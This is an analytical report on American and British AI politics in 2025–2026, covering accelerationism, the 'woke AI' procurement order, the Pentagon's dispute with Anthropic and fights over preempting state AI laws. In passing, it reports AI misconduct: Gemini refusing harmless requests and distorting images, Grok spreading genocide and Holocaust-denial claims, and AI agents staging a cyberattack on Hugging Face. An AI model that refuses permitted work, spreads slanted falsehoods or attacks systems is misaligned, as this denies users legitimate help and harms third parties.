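Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the renaming and the refusal to sign as hints that Britain would follow the United States towards unfettered innovation. It wrongly reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Accelerationists tend to find this concern about loss of human control the least persuasive. In 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

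The United States renamed its own institute in June 2025.

### The American Dynamism Summit

After Paris, a journalist suggested that the speech had exposed a tension between the techno-optimists and the populist right in Trump's coalition. Vance responded on March 18 at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit, where he claimed to belong to both "tribes". NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* named Elon Musk and Steve Bannon as typical of the two sides.

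Vance argued that technologists and populists both had reason to oppose cheap labour. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), he said that rich countries had expected to keep designing products while poorer ones made them, but the countries that did the manufacturing became good at design as well. American companies that could hire cheap workers abroad, or immigrants at home, had little reason to innovate. Tariffs and strict immigration control, he argued, would protect workers and force companies to innovate, which would raise wages. He also promised lower taxes, cheaper energy and fewer regulations.

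The last step of Vance's argument, from innovation to wages, is weak. His main example was the cash machine, which people in the 1970s had expected to replace bank tellers. He said that more people now work in customer service in finance than before its invention, doing more interesting work for better pay. But a cash machine does one part of a teller's job, while AI companies hope to build systems that can do whole jobs. Vance also mentioned the argument that higher wages at McDonald's lead to more ordering kiosks, and said it was good for companies to innovate when they lacked cheap labour. This example works against him, because a populist would ask what happened to the cashiers.

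Vance seemed to understand the populists' worry. He recalled a dinner in Silicon Valley in 2016 or 2017 at which he asked a chief executive what would give people a sense of purpose if they lost their jobs. The executive replied, "Digital, fully immersive gaming," and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

He also said he had been "very moved by Marc's manifesto from a few years ago about America", and went on to call Americans "a nation of builders". This description fits Marc Andreessen's essay *It's Time to Build* better than his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote the essay in April 2020, two years before e/acc had a name, about America's failure to make enough medical equipment, housing and much else. If Vance did mean *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, this is a rare case of a senior official praising a text that recommends e/acc's founders.

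Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, argues that a shared commitment to accelerationism holds together the alliance between the American far right and technology billionaires. Vance described the alliance differently, offering technology investors deregulation and tax cuts in exchange for accepting tariffs and less immigration. His public reasons may not be his real ones, but he would not have needed to spend a speech reconciling the two groups if accelerationism had already united them.

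### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Brookings (2026) found that spreading and adopting AI had replaced safety as the organising theme. Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, gave Vance credit for the change, recalling in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the vice president had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". But India had its own reasons to care about adoption. According to Sanger, Modi spoke before Vance in Paris and gave a much longer talk than Macron's, about bringing AI to more than a billion Indians.

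Kratsios was blunter than Vance about international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said, as quoted in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He urged other countries to achieve "AI sovereignty", or control over their own AI, by buying American technology. A country that runs its hospitals on American chips and models may not have much control over them, though it could keep its data at home.

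This time the United States signed the declaration, along with Britain and China. The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for public trust but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). They also said all of humanity should share fairly in AI's benefits, which is close to what "inclusive" had meant in Paris. Brookings inferred that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global institutions. AI companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments.

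India also joined Pax Silica during the summit, Fortune (2026) reported, and this was more useful to the Americans than a declaration. The American-led alliance aims to secure the supply of chips and counter China's AI efforts.

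## How Republicans recast AI safety as censorship, "woke AI" and a hoax

In Paris, Vance mocked image generators for depicting George Washington as black, recalling an embarrassment at Google a year earlier. In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, found that its pictures of America's founders, popes and Vikings included women and people of various races, even when they hadn't asked for this. Some of its German soldiers from the Second World War were black or Asian. Google soon stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Republicans took the episode as proof of political bias in AI, and over the next two and a half years they extended the complaint to most of what people called AI safety.

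### The Gemini images

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained the mistake on the company's blog. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the model to show a range, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

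Conservatives concluded that Google cared more about diversity than accuracy. AI safety researchers could see a small example of a problem they study, where a model pursues its developers' goal in situations the developers did not foresee. Both readings are reasonable, because Google's staff chose the goal but failed to control how the model applied it. There is no good evidence that anyone in government asked for the pictures.

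Andreessen had made a similar complaint eight months earlier, in his June 2023 essay against "doomers". He compared efforts to align AI with human values to the "trust and safety" teams that moderate social media, and warned that the same sort of people would use both to control what others could say. This is the earliest link between e/acc's circle and the argument Republicans later made. But Republicans had been accusing social media companies of censorship for years, and Elon Musk had complained about "woke" AI in 2022, so they could easily have made the argument without Andreessen.

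### The congressional inquiries

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, was already investigating whether Biden's officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts. After the Gemini episode, he asked Google's parent company for documents about it. In December 2024 his staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report accusing Biden's government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. Much of its evidence came from public policy, such as efforts to prevent discrimination by algorithms and federal grants for tools to detect misinformation. The staff recommended that the government stop funding such research and stay out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with Biden's officials about AI.

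Jordan had turned a complaint about a company into one about the government. Google is free to build a chatbot with any political slant, so Congress could do little about Gemini if Google had acted on its own. If officials had pressured Google into it, they might have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but it would be hard to prove that the pressure caused Gemini's behavior. In June 2024, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar case about social media because the plaintiffs could not show that officials were responsible for the removal of their posts.

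Senator Ted Cruz extended the suspicion of social media moderators to researchers who worried about AI catastrophe and had no role in moderating content. In November 2024 he asked the attorney general to look into foreign influence on American AI policy. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and asked whether it should have registered as a foreign agent.

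### Whether the charge of censorship is fair

By early 2025 Republicans were attacking content moderation and efforts to prevent bias and catastrophe under the single label of "safety". Goldman noted that fairness specialists and researchers who feared human extinction had often disagreed about priorities and tone, though both groups lost influence under Trump.

The censorship charge fits content moderation best. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a disputed medical claim limits what people can read, and they have reason to worry if an official asked for the filter.

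The criticism fits some efforts against bias, since Google's adjustments made Gemini's pictures less accurate. But much of this work concerns decisions about people. A bank that checks whether its software rejects black applicants whose finances match those of successful white applicants isn't suppressing anyone's speech. Trump's budget office kept risk rules for federal uses of AI that can seriously affect people's rights.

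Work on catastrophic risk is the part of AI safety least related to censorship. Developers restrict information when they train a model not to explain how to make a nerve agent, but few Republicans objected to that. Most of the other work, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing whether a model deceives its users, has nothing to do with political opinion.

Biden had grouped these issues before Republicans did, putting biological weapons, civil rights and biased algorithms into one executive order under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI. AI companies also often use similar training methods to stop a chatbot from insulting people and from explaining how to make a bomb. A critic who saw only the word "safety" could easily mistake all of this for one project.

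Trump's officials sometimes distinguished AI safety work they considered political from work on security risks. In the AI Action Plan, they told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but they also called for tests of whether models could help people make weapons.

### New instructions for researchers

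The standards institute had begun changing its language before the plan came out. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in WIRED that it had sent new terms to outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. It had previously encouraged them to find and correct discrimination by models on grounds such as race, sex, age or wealth. In the new terms, the institute dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also left out tools for tracing the origin of digital content.

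The second half of that phrase closely follows Trump's January order on AI, so the institute was probably matching its paperwork to the president's wording. People whose jobs depended on the institute could see which words to avoid, though the change did not forbid anyone to study dangerous models. Researchers who had never worked on bias also lost the name of their field.

### The "Preventing Woke AI" order

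Trump signed the order on "woke AI", *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025, alongside the AI Action Plan. Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump called "an existential threat to reliable AI". He gave three examples without naming the products. The first is plainly Gemini's pictures of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model responded that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

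The order covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and tells federal agencies to buy only those that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build political judgements into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

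The second principle has a large exception. Trump told the budget office to let companies comply by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for instance by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions that guide its answers). A company could therefore sell the government a chatbot that made ideological judgements if it explained where they came from.

Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order applies only to what agencies buy, so Google could still offer the public any version of Gemini.

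### What companies must give the government

The budget office published its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. The office's director, Russell Vought, repeated the two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) but dropped the order's reference to DEI from the second. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts immediately and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The table shows the documents Vought required and some of the extra ones agencies could request.

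| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The developer's policy on acceptable use | The system prompt |
| A model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, known risks and test results | Results of the company's own tests for bias |
| Guides for users | The kinds of answers that filters block |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Changes made to comply with any government except the US federal government |

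The last item in the right-hand column covers American states as well as foreign countries. An agency could use it to find out whether a company had altered a model to satisfy California.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that companies would have to measure political bias in their models, but Vought's memo made those tests optional. The title of a legal commentary on Mondaq, *In bid to ban woke AI White House imposes transparency requirements*, describes the memo better. Most large developers already published much of what it required.

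Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them. He also exempted models obtained under free open-source licences, but advised agencies to check them before use. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies judge compliance

Each agency reads the company's documents and decides for itself whether a model complies. Vought did not set a test that a model must pass or a level of bias that would disqualify it. Agency staff can report answers that break the principles, and the company then gets a chance to correct the problem. If it refuses, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

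Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter AI rules, objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the government was letting companies assess their own models. She wanted independent tests. She pointed out that Vought had not said how much detail a model card needs, so companies could give vague answers. She also thought that users' complaints would usually reach only the company. That is partly unfair, because Vought told agencies to give their own staff ways to report bad answers, though he did not require the same for the public.

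Agencies had to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Most leading developers already had contracts. Musk's company xAI, for example, had agreed in September 2025 to supply its model Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. Under Vought's rules, that contract could run to its end without the new terms.

Grok was a good test of whether officials would enforce the order against a bias they had not complained about. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that by March 2026 the government had imposed no such consequences on xAI and was expanding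 its use of Grok, which the Pentagon offered on a platform open to more than three million people.

### Government conditions and e/acc

An effective accelerationist could defend the order as a customer's choice, since an agency that wants a chatbot to depict Vikings accurately can require that in its contract. The order creates no licensing requirement, leaves private sales alone and makes an exception for open models, which Verdon and bayeslord liked.

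The order fits less well with the founders' distrust of government. Verdon had argued that central authorities work from crude models of complicated systems, and deciding which answers are true and politically neutral is among the most complicated tasks a government could take on. Conditions on federal contracts could also change what the public sees, because the government is a very large customer and a company may not want to maintain separate versions of its model for officials and everyone else.

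Bayeslord distrusted government power over AI, whoever held it. By that standard, an order against left-wing bias is little better than Biden's instructions on discrimination, because a later president could keep the contract terms and redefine "ideological dogmas". In practice the order conflicted only mildly with this view, since Vought asked mainly for paperwork. The Republicans' quarrel with Google explains the order better than anything in Verdon's *Notes* does.

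### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his hopes and fears about AI. Sacks replied on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed Anthropic for much of the wave of state AI laws, which he said was hurting startups, and accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic-run states.

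The first charge resembled what Andreessen and Verdon had said about big AI companies in 2023. The second drew on the quarrel over Gemini. Clark had written about systems that might one day escape human control, a concern that has little to do with diversity policy, but Sacks could now attack both as parts of a single plan.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in a public statement. He listed where the company agreed with Trump, including on much of the AI Action Plan, and cited its work for the Defense Department. He pointed out that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to ruin them. He also noted that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

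That exemption addresses the complaint about startups fairly well, but it does less to rule out regulatory capture by large companies. Anthropic already published the kind of safety plans California required, so the law probably cost it less than it cost a large rival without such plans. A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it. But capture is a poor explanation for Anthropic's behaviour as a whole, because companies seeking favourable rules don't usually pick public fights with the officials who write them.

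### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was soon in a far more expensive fight with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the company had signed a $200 million contract with the department that prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

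The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that already relied on them six months to do so. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth said he would label it a supply chain risk, and accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. He also said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal decision of March 3 was narrower, covering the systems of Hegseth's department, including contractors' work on them. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

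Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. She permanently barred the measures challenged in her court as unconstitutional punishment for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) quotes her finding that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious".

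On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to disrupt or spy on its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought this could cover a supplier that builds limits into its own model. Those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The department was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, after a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in a military operation abroad.

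Katsas rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation. Hegseth had already asked for the same term in AI contracts generally, which supports that finding. But Hegseth's demand that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic went well beyond what the department needed to protect its own computers, and Trump's insult was about politics. Officials probably had both contractual and political motives, and the attack on "woke AI" gave them a ready way to describe a company that refused their demands.

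The military has a serious argument for wanting control, because commanders can't easily plan around a supplier that may object halfway through an operation. Yet the department could have declined to buy Claude without calling its maker a security risk. In its appeal, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a technology trade group, shared the worry and called the decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

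The case also split people who had worked together on Trump's AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Dean Ball joined after drafting the AI Action Plan, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did a group of OpenAI and Google employees. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute supported the government. E/acc's founders had feared that officials would decide which organisations could have powerful AI, and Hegseth's February 27 announcement came close to that.

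Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had overturned rulings for the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

### The "hoax" campaign of September 2026

By September 2026, the argument had moved from bias and market power to whether the danger was real. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm, and Amodei called for slower AI development, with support from Altman and Musk. Conservative writers were suspicious. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) questioned the resignation on September 10, and a day later *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) called the alarm orchestrated.

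Sacks called the people behind such warnings a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he said included former Biden officials. He and his "All-In" co-hosts suggested that the new alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming election and the threat open models posed to the big laboratories. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks later suggested the resignation itself was "orchestrated".

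The suspicion had some basis. The heads of three competing companies had spoken up within days of each other, two months before an election, and all of them could gain from rules that restrained open models. But a coordinated warning can still be true, and Amodei had cited a real event, a July cyberattack on the company Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's AI agents.

In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), Vance said on September 14 that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that this seemed like "a bit of a trojan horse". In Paris, he had raised nearly the same question about incumbents, but this time he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address AI's risks and keep America ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

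Trump went much further the same day, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quoted his claim that he had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. Later he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at the "All-In" summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

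Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argued that Trump was adding his own grievances to his Silicon Valley allies' existing claim that someone had manufactured the panic over AI. Trump grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, and Basu thinks he saw the AI boom as his own achievement, which his enemies wanted to spoil. The timing fits this account, since Sacks and his co-hosts had called the alarm a psyop the week before. But conservative websites were saying much the same thing that week, so Trump could have picked up the idea from either source.

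Trump also left out the main part of his allies' argument, Sacks's accusation that Anthropic sought regulation because it would profit. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would bankrupt the companies are an unlikely way for them to capture the market. Vance's Trojan horse was much closer to Sacks's theory, and to Verdon's.

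Two days after Trump's posts, an X account linked to the Department of War published a picture of him with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026). E/acc had begun as a joke about effective altruists, and now the government was mocking them too. But by 2026 attacking effective altruists was also a way of attacking Anthropic, whose refusal in February had angered Hegseth for his own reasons.

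Basu described Trump as an accelerationist from the start, but according to Horowitz, Trump called AI "very scary" in 2024. Two years later, he still wanted to beat China but no longer admitted to any fear of AI. His allies may have persuaded him, but he had a more immediate reason to change his tone, since Democrats were campaigning against his refusal to regulate AI and the election was seven weeks away.

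## The fight within the Republican Party over state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, and accelerationists most wanted them to pass a law stopping states from regulating AI. Overriding state law with federal law on the same subject is called preemption. Two attempts to pass such a law failed that year, largely because some Republicans objected. Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order.

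### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the first attempt to block state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in May 2025. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term was so broad that it could cover software that scores job applicants or recommends an insurance price, even if nobody would think of it as AI.

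States could still enforce criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to use, and general laws, such as those against fraud, that treated AI like any other technology. Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend.

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Senator Ted Cruz, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, David Sacks and Howard Lutnick all supported the moratorium, as did Andreessen Horowitz and several of the largest technology companies. E/acc's own lobby group, the Alliance for the Future, was a very small part of this coalition.

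Republicans had chosen the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But everything in such a bill must be mainly about federal money, which a ban on state laws is not. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of grants. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for bringing fast internet to places without it.

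After questions from the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, Cruz said the condition would apply only to $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, argued that his wording still put the older grants at risk. If Cruz was right, the average state stood to lose about $10 million, an amount California could easily have refused.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

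By then many Republicans outside Washington opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in late June. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium intact. This was a serious threat because the House had passed the bill by only one vote.

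Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the pause's effect on her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She had also spent years on a federal bill to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

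That phrase was the weak point because almost any child safety law burdens a company that makes chatbots, and a court would have had to decide how much of a burden was too much. Child safety groups objected, as did Steve Bannon and his ally Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the wording could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

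The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost. A vote on the compromise a day earlier would have been much closer. But the result showed that Republican senators saw no benefit in going on record in defense of the moratorium, even though the president's AI adviser wanted it.

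### The defence bill

Supporters of federal preemption tried again in November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was considering putting it into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly asked for one federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one.

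On November 19, a draft executive order on the same subject leaked. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) described a plan to restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, as Cruz had proposed, but without an act of Congress. Opponents of preemption now had a second proposal to fight. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called taking away the states' power "a subsidy to Big Tech". In early December, Scalise said that the defence bill was not the right place for the preemption provision, and Congress passed the bill without it.

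The second defeat is in some ways more revealing than the first. Senators could blame the July defeat on the hurried drafting of a huge budget bill. By December, Trump had personally asked for preemption, and Republican leaders still couldn't find the votes to include it in a must-pass bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its stated policy, as quoted by the legal research institute LawAI, is to sustain American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order works through lawsuits, grants and federal agencies. The law firm ZwillGen wrote in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts against them.

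Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated trade between states, that existing federal law already overrode it, or that the attorney general considered it unlawful for another reason. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws and identify those the task force should challenge. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) required the secretary to consult several of the president's advisers, including the AI czar, so Sacks would have had a say in which states' laws the government challenged.

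The funding condition applied only to BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid for its new networks. This came to about $21 billion because many states' building plans had cost less than expected. Trump also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

Trump asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios to recommend a federal law, and said their proposal should not override state laws on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting rules) or on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions applied to the proposed law, and the order did not forbid the task force from suing over a child safety law.

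Sacks presented the exemptions as part of his answer to conservative critics. That week he promised that the policy would protect the "four Cs": child safety, communities, creators and freedom from censorship. Blackburn, DeSantis and Hawley had raised most of these concerns. E/acc's founders had not asked for such a list, and Sacks's use of it shows how much the accelerationists now needed the populists' consent.

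### What the order has produced

| Task | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | Set up the task force in January 2026; sought to join one lawsuit and filed a statement in another |
| List "onerous" state laws by March 11 | Commerce Department | Not published by late April |
| Tie leftover broadband money to state AI laws by March 11 | Commerce Department | Guidance repeatedly delayed |
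| Explain by March 11 how consumer protection law may override state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | Draft released for comment on July 1 |
| Consider a national reporting standard | Federal Communications Commission | Not due until 90 days after Commerce's list |
| Recommend a federal law | White House | Framework published on March 20 |

A January 9 memo created the task force, as the department pointed out to S&P Global. All three agency tasks due on March 11 ran late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted in the agencies' defence that they had to quickly devise new legal theories that would survive in court.

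The first lawsuit concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. The act required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending to disclose information and guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case about two weeks later. This appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government has tried to strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

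The Justice Department claimed that Colorado's AI law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. An assistant attorney general accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department did not argue that a patchwork of state laws was unworkable. An argument about trade between states might have been harder to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

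Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed a new version on May 14 that relies mainly on telling people when companies use AI to make decisions about them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Trump's officials can claim some credit for the change, but Polis had doubted the original law since signing it, and Colorado legislators were already trying to change it when xAI sued.

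In a draft statement of July 1, the Federal Trade Commission said that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to override state law at all.

In August the Justice Department commented on a Minnesota law that is much harder to call ideological. The law forbids websites and apps from letting users make realistic nude images of real people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argued that the law violated free speech, and said that its own policies already banned such images. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on whether to suspend the law, but argued that it went further than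 federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

A judge refused to suspend the law on September 4, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the state could now fine companies under it. The ruling settled little about the states' powers. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge mainly faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months to sue and found no irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The case was a politically odd one for the administration to enter, since few populist Republicans would defend software that digitally undresses people.

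The threat to broadband funding has made states nervous, but there is no documented case so far of a state losing money over it. In March the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, postponed guidance on which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In June she promised it "this summer" (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* found it still unclear how Commerce would enforce the condition. In September the agency said it would spend some of the money on homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed, but that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

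Much of this money would go to rural areas, where Republicans do well. Withholding it from a Republican state over a chatbot law would anger the people whose support Trump needs, which may be one reason for the delay.

Direct pressure on Republican legislators has probably had more effect than formal measures. Axios described White House calls to Republican-led states about bills it disliked as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". Even so, dozens of states, including Florida, were still moving ahead with AI policies when the March deadline arrived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Big Deadline* (2026).

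### The case against fifty sets of rules

Accelerationists have a reasonable argument for national rules. A company in Texas can release a model online and have users in every state the same day. If the states' rules differ, the company must build several versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which lets California's legislature make policy for people in Ohio who never voted for it. Legal costs are also harder for a startup with ten employees to bear than for Google. In a letter to Commerce published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, lawmakers added that conflicting laws could make America lose its lead over China, and that general laws already protected consumers from many AI risks.

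The argument is strongest against laws like Colorado's original act, which imposed duties on ordinary businesses as well as developers. If twenty states had each written their own version, a small company selling hiring software would have struggled to comply with all of them.

The argument that differing state laws burden AI companies works less well against state safety laws for frontier models. By the end of 2025, California and New York had such laws, both aimed at very large developers, and New York's governor had negotiated changes that brought the state's law close to California's. Supporters of preemption often cited the more than a thousand AI bills that state legislators introduced that year, but most bills never pass. Many of the roughly hundred measures that passed dealt with matters such as fake sexual images or the government's own use of AI. Companies also cope with different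 state laws on privacy, insurance and employment, at some cost.

The larger problem, which Anton Leicht complained about, was that accelerationists offered almost nothing to replace the state laws. The House bill contained no federal rule, and people who want one rule instead of fifty should be able to say what it is.

### The populist right's objections

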